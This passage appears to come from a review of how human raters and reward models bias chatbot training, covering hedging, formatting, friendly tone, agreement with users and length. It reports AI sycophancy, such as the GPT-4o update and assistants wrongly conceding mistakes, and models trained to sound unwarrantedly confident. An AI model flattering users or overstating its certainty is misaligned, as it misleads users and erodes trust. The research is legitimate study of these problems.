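In the overconfident condition, five of the first 20 answers were wrong but worded emphatically. Participants relied on these answers 73% of the time, and their accuracy over the first 20 questions was 76%. The system was perfectly calibrated for the remaining 30 questions, but accuracy rose only to 86%. Some participants had also begun to rely on hedged answers, though every hedged answer in this condition was wrong, apparently because the confident mistakes had led them to discount the system's wording.

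Misplaced hedges did less lasting harm. In another condition, five of the first 20 answers were right but hedged. Accuracy was 66% at first, then rose to 98% once the wording matched the facts. Each condition began with 25 people, and the researchers excluded the worst-scoring fifth, so the exact figures are uncertain. Still, the difference between 86% and 98% is large for two groups that had seen the same number of misleading answers.

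A rater who compares chatbot answers normally picks one, moves on to the next pair and never learns which was right. The closest experiment is in *Cheap talk and credibility* by Sah, Moore and MacCoun (2013). They asked 377 people to guess strangers' weights from photographs, with help from a fictional adviser who was either about 95% or about 30% confident. Some participants learned after each guess how accurate the advice had been, some never learned, and some could find out by giving up a ticket in a prize lottery.

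The researchers measured how far each person moved toward the adviser's estimate, from 0 for ignoring the advice to 1 for adopting it. Participants who got free feedback moved 0.82 of the way toward accurate advisers and 0.53 toward inaccurate ones. The adviser's confidence made no significant difference to them, and they rated advisers who were confident and wrong as the least credible. For participants without feedback, the adviser's accuracy made no difference, but they moved 0.93 of the way toward confident advisers and 0.60 toward unconfident ones.

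The participants who had to pay for feedback are the most like raters, who have to spend time to check an answer. They bought feedback an average of 1.58 times out of a possible five when the adviser was unconfident, and only 0.63 times when the adviser was confident. The adviser's accuracy had no effect on how often they bought it. If raters behave the same way, confidence makes them more likely to believe an answer and less likely to check it. They would then do the least checking on confident wrong answers, which need it most.

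Sah and colleagues gave each participant in this experiment a single adviser, whereas a rater usually sees two answers. If the answers contradict each other, at least one must be wrong, so the rater knows there is something to check. But if only one of them is hedged, the rater can choose quickly by the wording instead of checking.

Training on such choices can also undermine the assumption that makes the confidence heuristic work. A person who is often confidently wrong loses credibility once others find out, but a policy earns the same reward for unwarranted confidence as for warranted confidence unless the reward model can distinguish the two. In the GPT-3 and Llama 2 families, Zhou and colleagues found that models from before RLHF produced more hedges than emphatic phrases, while those trained with RLHF did the reverse. Hosking and colleagues found that a Llama 2 model trained with RLHF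 sounded more assertive than other models whose answers scored equally well. They call this evidence preliminary because the models differed in other ways. Later work summarised in *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) suggests that models still hedged little in 2025.

### Hedges in recent tests

In *One Bias After Another* (March 2026), Fein, Lamparth and colleagues tested five reward models on questions with known answers, adding "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" to some of the answers. They argue that a reward model able to answer the question should score a direct right answer highest, followed by a hedged right answer, a hedged wrong answer and a direct wrong answer. On this view, a model is biased if it scores a direct wrong answer above a hedged wrong one, but not if it scores a direct right answer above a hedged right one, since the doubt was unnecessary.

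All five reward models had this bias. When the right answer was hedged, they picked it over a direct wrong one less often, by an average of 22.6 percentage points and a range of 9.4 to 30.6. Skywork-Llama-8B, which led a public ranking of reward models at the time, scored a hedged right answer above a direct wrong one only 26.5% of the time on multiple-choice mathematics problems. When both answers to these problems were wrong, it favoured the hedged one 0.7% of the time.

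The smallest drop in accuracy came from an older reward model that Zhou and colleagues had earlier tested on opening phrases alone. In that test, plain openings scored 4.03 on average, emphatic ones 0.82 and hedged ones −1.86. By the Bradley-Terry formula, a plain opening would win 99.7% of comparisons with a hedged one. The preference datasets behind the model show no preference that lopsided, though the model had nothing but the opening phrase to score. Its small drop in the newer test doesn't show that it treats hedged answers fairly, because it had little accuracy to lose. Even without hedges, it could hardly tell right answers from wrong ones on school mathematics.

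Fein and colleagues removed most of the penalty for hedging without retraining. They recorded a reward model's internal activity on hedged and direct versions of the same answers, and used the average difference between the two as a direction representing hedging. They then subtracted that component from the activity before the model calculated its score. The average penalty fell to between −3.6 and 1.8 points, while average accuracy on a general test of reward models stayed at 70.1%. After the change, the models generally scored direct answers higher on questions they could get right and hedged answers higher on questions they got wrong. They had evidently encoded something about their own uncertainty that the penalty had hidden. The researchers tried only one hedge, and a milder one might have drawn a smaller penalty to begin with.

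Hedges can help people catch mistakes. In *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026), 210 participants read records of a puzzle game in which a worker placed pieces by following a helper's instructions. They judged whether the worker's latest move was correct and whether to accept it. When the worker's messages were generic, participants accepted 78.3% of wrong moves. More descriptive messages reduced this to 57.1%, and hedged ones to 36.4%. Participants who could see the board accepted 30.1%, so hedged messages prevented nearly as many mistakes as seeing the board did.

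Hedging also lowered the average rating of how correct the moves seemed, from 77.6 out of 100 to 56.1. Participants separated right moves from wrong ones better with hedged messages than with generic ones, so they weren't just growing suspicious of everything. But a reward model trained on these ratings would score the generic messages higher, even though they led people to accept twice as many wrong moves.

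The benefit depended on where the hedges came from. In an exploratory condition, messages carried a hedge only when a measure of the model's own uncertainty passed a threshold. Participants then accepted 50.2% of wrong moves and didn't show the same improvement in telling right moves from wrong ones. *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (2025) notes that readers also differ in how much doubt they take a given phrase to express. In the study by Zhou and colleagues, participants split almost evenly over "I think it's".

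## Formatting, friendly tone and agreement with the user

Chatbots often format their answers with headers, bullet points and bold text. Like length, these features are visible before the rater has read a word, but they seem to matter much less. In the Arena votes that Chen and colleagues analysed, the coefficients were 0.0290 for headers, 0.0201 for lists and 0.0135 for bold text, compared with 0.2381 for length. Between equally strong models, an answer with one standard deviation more headers than its rival, and otherwise the same, would win 50.7% of the votes. With the same lead in lists and bold text as well, it would win 51.6%, while an equal lead in length alone would give it 56%.

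Simple counts make formatting look more important. *From Lists to Emojis* (Zhang, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) compared the winning and losing answers in 49,865 Arena votes and in 169,927 comparisons from AlpacaEval, a benchmark in which OpenAI's model GPT-4 judges the answers. Except for length, the figures below are the percentages of answers that contained each feature.

| Feature | Winners and losers, human voters | Winners and losers, GPT-4 as judge |
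| --- | --- | --- |
| Average length in words | 192 and 160 | 325 and 239 |
| Bold text | 7.6% and 4.5% | 42.8% and 16.8% |
| Lists | 38.8% and 31.7% | 61.7% and 50.0% |
| Exclamation marks | 18.5% and 15.8% | 23.3% and 21.8% |
| Emojis | 0.73% and 0.62% | 1.99% and 1.40% |
| Links | 1.20% and 1.08% | 1.58% and 1.32% |

Among the human votes, answers with bold text won about 63% of the time and answers with lists about 55%. These figures don't account for answer length or model strength, and better models may use more bold text. That would explain why the advantage nearly disappears in the Arena coefficients.

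Zhang and colleagues conclude that people favour longer text, bold, lists and exclamation marks, but don't share GPT-4's bias toward emojis and links. The table only weakly supports the claim about emojis and links, since the answers people preferred had slightly more of both. But emojis were so rare that the difference comes to about 55 answers out of nearly 50,000, which could be close to chance. The Arena analysis is better evidence for their conclusion about emojis. With tone, length and formatting equal, the number of emojis had essentially no effect on votes (coefficient −0.0039).

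GPT-4's preference is much clearer. When Zhang and colleagues removed only the emojis from answers, GPT-4 favoured the original 87% of the time, and the result for links was the same. They ran this test on models, not people.

### Easy reading and real help

Processing fluency is psychologists' term for how easily a person takes in a text. Readers don't always notice why a text feels easy, and they may attribute the feeling to its content. In experiments, people have been somewhat more likely to believe an unfamiliar statement when the print stood out clearly from its background, even though the colour of the print had no bearing on whether the statement was true.

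Readers could mistake a tidy answer for a knowledgeable one. Suppose a chatbot gives instructions for descaling a coffee machine in five numbered steps, and the third step would damage the machine. A reader who finds the steps easy to follow may take that as a sign that the writer knew the subject.

Numbered steps are also useful, because someone standing at the machine with wet hands can look away and find step four again. A rater who prefers them for that reason would still prefer them after checking the answer, so the preference isn't a bias. Whether formatting helps depends on the content. An argument in which each point depends on the one before can lose its connections when a chatbot splits it into bullets.

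An experiment could separate fluency from useful structure by showing people right and wrong answers, with and without formatting, and counting the mistakes they catch. Fluency should raise the ratings of right and wrong answers alike. Useful structure should also make mistakes easier to find, because a reader can check one step at a time. Arena votes can't separate the two effects because they don't record which answers were right. They do suggest that any effect of fluency through headers, lists and bold text is small on average. It may be larger elsewhere. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) found that in one set of training data for reward models, annotators chose the structured answer 65.5% of the time when only one of the two had structure.

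Fluency is also a poor explanation for the preference for longer answers, which take more work to read.

### Friendly answers

To study tone, Chen and colleagues had a language model sort Arena answers into five categories based only on how they were written. "Very positive" meant extremely enthusiastic and cheerful, "positive" meant friendly and supportive, and "neutral" meant calm and factual. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time and negative ones 78%. Positive answers beat neutral ones 59% of the time.

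Very negative answers (angry, sarcastic or strongly dismissive ones) were an exception, beating neutral answers 54% of the time and mildly negative ones 65% of the time. Chen and colleagues think this likely reflects users who asked the chatbot to "roast" them. Those users' votes reward a sarcastic answer for following instructions more than for its tone.

The 64% overstates how much cheerfulness matters, because it doesn't account for answer length or model strength. With those included, the coefficients were 0.0285 for a very positive tone and −0.0258 for a neutral one, about the same size as the coefficient for headers. The largest in magnitude was −0.0428, for a negative tone. The adjustment still lowered the rankings of Grok-3 and an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick, both known for an expressive style, and raised that of the more subdued Claude 3.7.

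Wanting a friendly answer is reasonable, and most people would probably still want one after reflection. But cheerful answers often also tell users they are right, and Arena's tone categories don't separate warmth from agreement.

### Agreement depends on the user

Unlike an answer's length, its agreement with the user depends on who is asking. For example, "Yes, that rent increase is unreasonable" agrees with a tenant but disagrees with the landlord. A model therefore can't win approval from both with a single style, and has to detect signs of what each user believes. Researchers call it sycophancy when a model agrees with or flatters the user at the expense of accuracy.

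Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, looked for its source in 15,000 pairs of answers that crowdworkers had compared for Anthropic. They had GPT-4 label each pair on 23 features, such as which answer was more truthful, more assertive or a better match for the user's beliefs. They then fitted a formula much like the one Arena uses for style:

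P(answer A is preferred) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + … + α₂₃φ₂₃)))

Each φ (phi) is 1 if answer A has more of a feature, −1 if answer B has more, and 0 if they are equal. Each α (alpha) is that feature's fitted weight. The formula correctly predicted 71.3% of the choices not used to fit it, about as many as a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data.

Matching the user's beliefs, biases and preferences was consistently among the features that best predicted which answer won, though not always the top one. Its effect was modest, because no feature changed an answer's chance of winning by more than about 6 percentage points. Truthfulness also helped an answer win.

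The feature counts any match with the user's beliefs, including beliefs that are correct. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, tried to separate warranted from unwarranted agreement. A language model judged whether each user's claim was valid and how strongly each answer agreed with it. The researchers then took the percentage of pairs in which the preferred answer agreed more and subtracted the percentage in which it agreed less. They did this for Anthropic's data, Arena votes and Community Alignment, a dataset from annotators in five countries.

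| User's claim | Anthropic's crowdworkers | Arena voters | Community Alignment |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Factual, valid | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Moral or interpersonal, contested | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Moral or interpersonal, invalid | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

Many pairs were ties, including 70% of those in Community Alignment. Among the rest, the more agreeable answer won about 59% of the time in both Anthropic's and Arena's data, and 52% in Community Alignment.

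Bhattacharjee and colleagues argue that these results weaken the simple explanation that annotators teach models to flatter because they generally like agreement. Much of the preference for agreement appears where agreeing is appropriate. Even so, a reward model trained on many valid claims could learn to reward agreement, including agreement with invalid claims. The Arena column also fits their argument less well than the others, since its largest figure is for moral claims that the grader considered invalid.

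The difference may come from the raters' roles. Arena voters judge answers to their own prompts, and someone who has just described a quarrel with a sister has a stake in the answer. Anthropic asked its crowdworkers to choose as if they had written the requests. The instructions for Community Alignment may have encouraged annotators to think more about values. But the prompts and answers differed too, so we can't conclude from the table that having a stake caused the preference.

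### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, on April 25, 2025, and began to reverse it on April 28 because the model had become too sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them toward impulsive actions.

In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI describes how it uses thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers in training. It says that with the GPT-4o update it "focused too much on short-term feedback" and didn't fully account for how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. It promises to give much more weight to long-term satisfaction.

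This is a developer's diagnosis of its own product and not a controlled experiment, so it can't show how much of the change came from the buttons. But the diagnosis is plausible, because a person who presses thumbs-up is rating a single answer to their own question, without a second answer that might make its mistakes visible.

Sycophancy also predates that update. In 2023, Sharma and colleagues challenged five assistants' answers by saying, "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" Claude 1.3, one of the five, wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions. Some kinds of sycophancy increased during Claude 2's reinforcement learning, but they were already present when that stage began, so human ratings are probably only part of the cause.

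### How people rate an agreeable chatbot

*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports two large experiments on this question. In one, 804 people imagined themselves in a dispute from a Reddit forum, where readers had judged the writer to be in the wrong. Each participant read one AI answer that either took the writer's side or agreed with the Reddit readers. In the other, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a version of GPT-4o over eight rounds.

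Participants rated the quality of the sycophantic answers 9% higher in both experiments, trusted the model more, and said they were 13% more likely to use it again. After the live conversations, those who had talked to the sycophantic version rated themselves about one point higher on a seven-point scale of how right they were, and were less willing to apologise or make amends. The version published in *Science*, *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026), reports three experiments with 2,405 people in all and again finds that sycophantic answers made people less willing to repair the relationship.

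The 9% is hard to interpret because the live experiment had no neutral chatbot. The researchers instructed the model to treat the person's actions either as justified or as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". They had asked for ambiguous conflicts, so the condemning version may often have been less fair. Participants might have rated it lower for that reason rather than because they wanted flattery. The Reddit disputes are less open to this objection, since other people had already found the writer at fault.

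Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, used a milder comparison. They assigned 200 people to discuss three policy questions, such as a four-day working week, with one of four versions of the same model. They instructed one version to put accuracy ahead of agreement while remaining respectful, one to be more sycophantic and one to be less sycophantic, and gave the fourth no special instructions. Participants gave the accuracy-first version an average of 3.66 out of 5 for respect, against 4.47 for the most sycophantic version. Satisfaction was also lowest with the accuracy-first version.

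Neither of the more sycophantic versions scored significantly higher than the ordinary model, which already agreed with users' stated views 72% to 80% of the time in separate tests. In another test, a simulated user kept arguing for a wrong answer. The accuracy-first version finished with the right answer 82% of the time, the ordinary one 60% and the most sycophantic one 9%. The participants never saw those failures because they were discussing matters of opinion, so they can't have knowingly preferred a less accurate assistant.

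*Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework* (2026) suggests that obvious flattery can backfire. Participants rated answers to personal and work conflicts, written at five levels from critical to "hyper-sycophantic". Trust and perceived competence were higher for neutral or affirming answers than for critical ones, but fell when the answers became sycophantic. An experiment that compares only endorsement with condemnation would miss this decline.

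Naveed and Fain acknowledge that they can't tell whether people disliked being disagreed with or disliked how the model did it. Cheng and colleagues have some evidence on this, because they also varied the tone of the answers about the Reddit disputes. Their regression implies that taking the writer's side raised trust in the model's moral character by about 0.6 points out of 7 when the wording was impersonal, and hardly at all when it sounded like a close friend's. When the answers told people they were wrong, the friendly wording raised trust by about 0.4 points. The margins of error are wide, but a chatbot may recover some of the trust it loses by disagreeing if it does so warmly.

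### Fooled, flattered or of the same mind

Someone who picks an answer that agrees with them may have been fooled by its arguments or enjoyed hearing that they were right. Or they may simply have judged both answers by what they already believed, so that the one that agreed looked correct and the other looked mistaken. The vote is the same in all three cases, but the explanations predict different votes when someone other than the user rates the answers or when the user learns the truth.

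| Rater | If agreement fools people | If agreement flatters people | If raters share the belief |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The user who stated the belief | Favours agreement | Favours agreement | Favours agreement |
| Someone else who holds it | Favours agreement | No preference | Favours agreement |
| Someone else with no opinion | Favours agreement | No preference | No preference |
| The user, after learning it is false | Rejects agreement | May still favour it | Rejects agreement |

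Bharadwaj and colleagues asked people who had not written the questions to judge answers to 100 opinionated questions, such as whether modern art is "just lazy" compared with classical techniques. They chose the more sycophantic answer only about half the time. This suggests that praise and eager agreement don't make an answer seem better argued, since that would have swayed outsiders too. However, outsiders may find praise aimed at someone else irritating, which would hide a small effect.

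Sharma and colleagues tested whether people prefer a truthful correction to a persuasive answer that agrees with a user's mistake. They wrote prompts in which a user stated one of 266 misconceptions. To make the agreeing answers as convincing as possible, they generated 4,096 for each prompt and kept the one that a reward model scored highest. Five crowdworkers without internet access then compared each agreeing answer with a correction. The crowdworkers tended to prefer the correction when it explained why the user was wrong, but less reliably for the harder misconceptions.

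Flattery can't explain the crowdworkers' mistakes, because the answers weren't agreeing with anything the crowdworkers had said. Some of them must have been fooled or have already believed the misconception. The experiment doesn't separate these two possibilities, and the second is a serious one because misconceptions are often popular. The reward model used to train Claude 2 made similar errors. It scored the agreeing answer above a bare correction 95% of the time and, for the hardest misconceptions, above an explained correction 45% of the time.

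Users who have a stake in the answer don't seem to notice when a chatbot is flattering them. Cheng and colleagues found that people called the sycophantic model "objective" or "fair" as often as they did the non-sycophantic one. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) cites work in which participants rated sycophantic models as less biased. These findings are evidence against the idea that people knowingly choose flattery, but people may still enjoy it without recognising it.

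Shared belief explains the same result without assuming that users are vain. A person who thinks they handled a quarrel well will naturally see a chatbot that agrees as a good judge of quarrels. *A Rational Analysis* treats sycophancy as a sampling problem, in which the user's beliefs influence what evidence the chatbot presents. A user who assumes that evidence is a fair sample has a sensible reason to grow more confident, even though the chatbot selected it to fit their beliefs.

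The last row of the table has had the least testing. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) comes nearest to testing it, and its result is in the title. But a label warns people about the chatbot without showing them that they are wrong about the quarrel. A better experiment would first record raters' beliefs, then give them prompts from users who share or reject those beliefs. It would keep the tone of the answers constant, then reveal the facts and ask for a second rating.

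The answer would affect how developers collect ratings. More time and a search engine should help raters who are fooled, and having outsiders rate answers instead of users should remove the effect of flattery. But outsiders wouldn't help much with a misconception that most of them share.

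## Telling a rater's bias from a rater's preference

A vote for a long answer is as hard to interpret as a vote for an agreeable one. The rater may like detail, or may have wrongly taken length as a sign that the answer was right. They may also have had no preference and picked an answer because the task required a choice. Only mistaking length for correctness is clearly a bias. Developers who correct for length need to know how common each explanation is, because a correction that removes a real preference makes a chatbot worse for the people who use it.

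### Opposite aims, identical votes

Collecting more votes won't separate a rater's bias from the rater's preference. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that an observer can't infer what a person wants from their behaviour without further assumptions. They describe a person by an aim, R, and a planner, p, which turns the aim into actions and so includes all of the person's errors. An observer sees only the resulting actions, p(R). For any behaviour and any aim, some planner would produce that behaviour from that aim, so behaviour alone can't rule out any aim.

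The exact opposite of a person's aim always fits as well as the aim itself. Let −p be the planner that acts on every aim as if it were the reverse, so that (−p)(R) = p(−R). Then (−p)(−R) = p(R), which means that a person with the opposite aim and the opposite errors does exactly the same things. Two raters might compare the answers about Rome and New York as follows:

| What the rater wants to pick | What the rater believes | Vote |
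| --- | --- | --- |
| The right answer | The longer answer is right | Longer |
| The wrong answer | The longer answer is wrong | Longer |

One contractor told Cox that they sometimes picked the worst answer on purpose, so a rater who wants to pick wrong answers is less absurd than it sounds. Giving raters a map can help distinguish such a saboteur from an honest rater if both read it correctly, since the honest rater should switch to the short answer and the saboteur should not. A saboteur who misread every map would also switch.

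Armstrong and Mindermann give the example of a poker player, Alice, who has a strong hand and calls Bob's bet. She may want his money and think from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter him by letting him win, and think from his confident play that his hand is even better.

The usual scientific preference for the simplest explanation that fits doesn't help here. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes both the aim and the planner. Reversing both adds only a few instructions, so the honest rater and the saboteur are about equally simple. Some useless explanations are simpler still, such as the idea that a rater wanted to cast exactly the votes they cast and therefore never made a mistake. A realistic explanation is longer because it has to specify which mistakes people make and how large each one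 is. Armstrong and Mindermann give only an informal argument for this last point.

### Assumptions that break the tie

People can still judge what others want, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share "normative assumptions", beliefs about what someone is likely to want and what counts as a roughly sensible way to pursue it. Several such assumptions would help to interpret ratings.

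One assumption is that raters want the right answer to a factual question, which makes a vote for the false answer about New York an error. This assumption doesn't help decide how warm a reply should sound. Another assumption is that people make fewer errors when they have more time and information. The definition of bias used here depends on this second assumption, because it treats the judgment a rater reaches after checking and thinking as the one that counts.

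A third assumption is that raters' errors are random, so any consistent tendency in their choices reflects a preference. Developers in effect assume this when they fit the Bradley-Terry formula to votes and train on the scores. The assumption is convenient, but it rules out systematic bias before anyone has looked for it.

### What votes can show

Regression on observed votes, such as Arena's style control, estimates how strongly a feature correlates with winning when other measured features are equal. It doesn't show how much of that correlation reflects raters' preferences and how much reflects error, and researchers have to decide in advance which features to measure.

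In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) identified features without having to name them first. They turned each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents a text's content, and subtracted one answer's embedding from the other's. They then trained a sparse autoencoder, a small neural network, to reconstruct each difference using an average of only four of 32 available features. A language model looked at five pairs in which each feature was prominent and described the feature in words, such as "uses emojis". Finally, the researchers estimated how each feature was related to the votes, controlling for length.

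With so few features, the method achieved 67% of a trained reward model's improvement over chance in predicting votes. When annotators explained a choice in writing, the explanation matched at least one of the pair's active features 60% of the time, compared with 33% for randomly chosen inactive ones. The features therefore capture much of what raters respond to, or at least say they respond to. Movva and colleagues caution that they can't be sure any feature causes the votes.

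For example, Movva and colleagues found that using headings, lists and bold text was associated with a win rate 19 percentage points higher in Arena votes, far more than the effect that style control attributes to formatting. They controlled only for length, whereas style control also accounts for which models wrote the answers, so much of the 19 points may reflect better models that happen to use more formatting. They also left out questions with objectively correct answers, such as those in mathematics and coding, so the two analyses cover different votes.

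The method can reveal leanings that nobody thought to test. Annotators for Community Alignment disfavoured answers that emphasised sustainability, by 34 points. Other leanings changed direction between datasets. Reddit users favoured definitive, unqualified answers by 8 points, while raters in PRISM, a dataset of conversations with people from many countries, disfavoured definitive opinions by the same amount. This reversal suggests that a confident tone doesn't simply fool everyone. PRISM includes many conversations about values and controversial topics, where a rater may reasonably want a neutral answer.

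A dataset also can't reveal a preference about a feature that never differs between the two answers in a pair. If they were always equally long, the votes would show no preference for length even if every rater had one.

### Changing one feature

A counterfactual pair is two versions of one answer that differ, as nearly as possible, in a single feature. If raters favour the longer version, the length or whatever came with it must have caused the preference, because both versions began as the same answer.

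Making such pairs by hand is slow, so researchers usually ask a language model to rewrite answers. The model tends to make other changes too, such as correcting spelling. *RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) deals with this by rewriting each answer twice. Suppose a feature adds w points to an answer's score from a reward model. The first rewrite removes the feature but also polishes the text, which adds u points. The original then scores w − u points more than the first rewrite, which understates the feature's effect. The second rewrite restores the feature and leaves the text polished, so it scores w points more than the first.

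The researchers tested the method on film reviews by estimating how beginning with a vowel affected a review's score. It should have had no effect. They added typos only to reviews that began with a vowel, and one of these scored −7.6. When GPT-4o rewrote it to begin with a consonant, the score rose to −5.6 because GPT-4o had also corrected the typos. A second rewrite, which began with a vowel again, still scored −5.6. Comparing the original with the first rewrite suggests that an opening vowel lowers the score by two points, while comparing the two rewrites correctly shows no effect. Across the whole set, the usual estimates became less accurate as the researchers added more typos, while the estimates from comparing two rewrites stayed near zero.

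Reber and colleagues prove that the errors cancel on average under two assumptions. The unintended changes must not depend on whether the model is adding or removing the feature, and their effect on the score must be the same with or without the feature. Length may violate the first assumption. A model might delete the warning to turn off the power when it shortens an answer, then add a sentence about the history of light switches when it lengthens the answer again.

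With this method, length had a much smaller effect on several leading reward models than it appeared to have in simple averages. Reber and colleagues conclude that the supposed length bias of reward models may come mainly from poor measurement. Their experiments involved no human raters, but researchers could show people the same kinds of pairs. Even then, they would learn what caused a vote but not whether the voter would stand by it.

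The type of added text can help distinguish a rater's bias from a preference, since hardly anyone wants padding. Bharadwaj and colleagues found that people mildly disfavoured answers with artificially exaggerated features, which is hard to explain if raters reward such features automatically.

Hu, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, varied the type of text more systematically, but they used GPT-4 as the judge. They divide an answer's quality into desirability, which includes qualities such as correctness and consistency and doesn't depend on length, and "information mass", the amount of information in the answer. Longer answers usually contain more information, which Hu and colleagues argue is the main reason they win.

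Their tests support this for GPT-4. An answer pasted three times in a row, which added length but no information, won less than half of its comparisons with the original. Long answers full of unrelated details also lost. When the instructions changed only how much detail to give, detailed answers beat ordinary ones, which beat concise ones.

Hu and colleagues measured information by conditional entropy, which is roughly how hard the answer's words are to predict from the prompt. Unpredictable text can be useless or false, and the long answer about New York contained plenty of information. People may also judge differently from GPT-4. In one of the paper's examples, about whether a tweet was offensive, GPT-4 chose the longer answer and people chose the shorter one.

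### Checking and reflection

The most direct way to measure bias is to have people vote quickly, then check the answers and vote again. In the earlier example, the longer answer's share of the votes fell from 60% to 55% after checking. On the Bradley-Terry scale, that cuts its lead from 0.41 to 0.20, so about half of the lead was bias, assuming that checking brings people's votes closer to what they want.

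Researchers more often compare hurried raters with other, better-informed people. Hosking and colleagues did this when they checked crowdworkers' error reports themselves. This works well for factual errors, because whether a claim is true doesn't depend on who checks it. It is less reliable for overall preferences, because an expert may know more than a crowdworker and also like a different style. A lawyer who prefers the longer of two memos may have noticed that the shorter one omits an exception, or may just be used to long memos.

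Considered judgments can also be unstable. Armstrong and Mindermann cite research in which the order of the questions changed how people assessed their own values. In another study they cite, people sometimes changed their minds about which choice was rational after hearing an argument for one of them. Two equally careful reflections could therefore lead to different estimates of the same bias.

### One number for each rater

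Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi (2026), in *BA-DPO*, estimate a separate bias for each rater. Their method adapts direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a policy on comparisons without a separate reward model. When answer A is long and answer B is not, the chance that rater k picks A becomes

P(rater k picks A) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(a − b + θₖ)))

where a and b are the answers' scores apart from any bias, and θₖ (theta) is how strongly rater k leans toward long answers. During training, the method attributes part of each vote to θₖ, and the policy doesn't learn that part.

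Suppose Ada's θ is 1.2 and Ben's is 0.4. If their votes overlap enough, we can infer that Ada leans toward length by 0.8 more than Ben does. But the same votes would result if long answers deserved 0.4 more, Ada's bias were 0.8 and Ben had none. Ferrara and colleagues prove that such votes can only determine the differences between raters' biases, not their average level, so a bias that everyone shares looks the same as real quality. This reduces Armstrong and Mindermann's problem to a single unknown number, but it determines how much the policy will favour long answers.

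By default, BA-DPO keeps the policy's tendency toward the feature where it was before preference training, but developers can set a target instead. Ferrara and colleagues call this choice "a normative decision" and suggest that a small set of judgments from annotators known to be unbiased could help developers make it. Finding such annotators would require checking their work for bias.

In a test with 60 simulated raters who had built-in biases toward names at the end of each answer, the method's estimates of the individual biases had correlations of 0.95 and 0.98 with the true values. To study length, Ferrara and colleagues used 30,847 real judgments by 227 annotators from the MultiPref dataset. Ordinary DPO increased a small model's average answer length from 289 to 384 tokens, and BA-DPO removed about half of the increase. That doesn't mean half of the annotators' preference for length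 was bias, because nobody knows the right length for these answers.

### When there is no settled preference

All of these methods assume that the rater had a view to express. As described earlier, Ghafouri and colleagues argue that many ratings don't reflect one. In PRISM, they found 683 pairs of nearly identical exchanges scored by the same person, and in 136 of those pairs the scores differed by at least 15 points out of 100. One person rated the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100.

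In 44 of the inconsistent pairs, the exchanges were identical. The researchers classified 25 of these as non-attitudes, meaning the person had no real preference, and 14 as preferences formed on the spot. Four more looked like mistakes in doing the task, and one looked like a genuine but unsettled opinion. In one example of a preference formed on the spot, a person gave the same neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model 87 points on one occasion and 54 on another, perhaps because it seemed balanced once and evasive the other time.

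These figures don't show how common non-attitudes are, because the researchers selected the 44 cases for being inconsistent. They also classified the cases partly by topic, treating a greeting as something nobody has a real preference about. Carelessness could also explain the inconsistencies, though Ghafouri and colleagues reply that they persist among people who pass attention checks. Pairwise comparisons may be steadier than scores out of 100, since someone's scores can change from day to day even if they always prefer the same answer.

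Consistency is a useful test of whether a rater has a view at all, but not of whether that view is a bias, because a rater who always mistakes length for accuracy would also be consistent.

Raters may also find more than one choice reasonable. In *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) call this indeterminacy and mention the effect of length on helpfulness as an example. They recommend comparing forced choices with "response sets", in which raters mark every option they consider reasonable.

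Suppose 60 of 100 raters choose the longer of two answers. If they could mark both as acceptable, 20 might accept only the longer answer, 10 only the shorter one, and 70 either. Of those 70, 40 must have chosen the longer answer when they had to pick. Most of the votes for the longer answer would then come from people who accepted both and needed some way to break a tie. A reward model trained on the forced choices would learn the same preference for length as if all 60 had accepted only the longer answer.

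The way raters break ties can affect which AI judge researchers choose. In an experiment on toxic comments, Guerdan and colleagues validated AI judges the usual way, against forced human choices, and this led them to select a judge that performed 34% worse than the one they selected when they allowed for indeterminacy. They haven't measured how many votes for longer answers are tie-breaks.

### The case for taste

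Perhaps most of these "biases" are what people like. If so, tastes in style should differ from person to person, as they do in food or music, and some evidence suggests they do. Fradkin and colleagues found that a minority of Arena users prefer shorter answers. *Feedback Forensics* (2025) compared several datasets on a scale where zero means no leaning. Raters favoured more verbose answers in both MultiPref (0.34) and PRISM (0.26), but they favoured more bold and italic text only in MultiPref (0.17, against 0.01 in PRISM). The answers also differed between the datasets, so the raters' tastes may not explain the whole gap.

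*Personalized Benchmarking* (Gârbacea, Wang and Tan, 2026) reports much larger differences. It ranks models separately for each of 115 active Arena users and compares the results with the overall ranking. The average correlation was only 0.04 with the Bradley-Terry formula and 0.43 with Elo, a rating system from chess. But these users had submitted an average of 59 queries across 20 models, so a typical model appeared only about six times per user. Rankings based on so few votes would vary widely between users even if everyone had the same taste, and the gap between the two methods suggests that much of the disagreement is noise.

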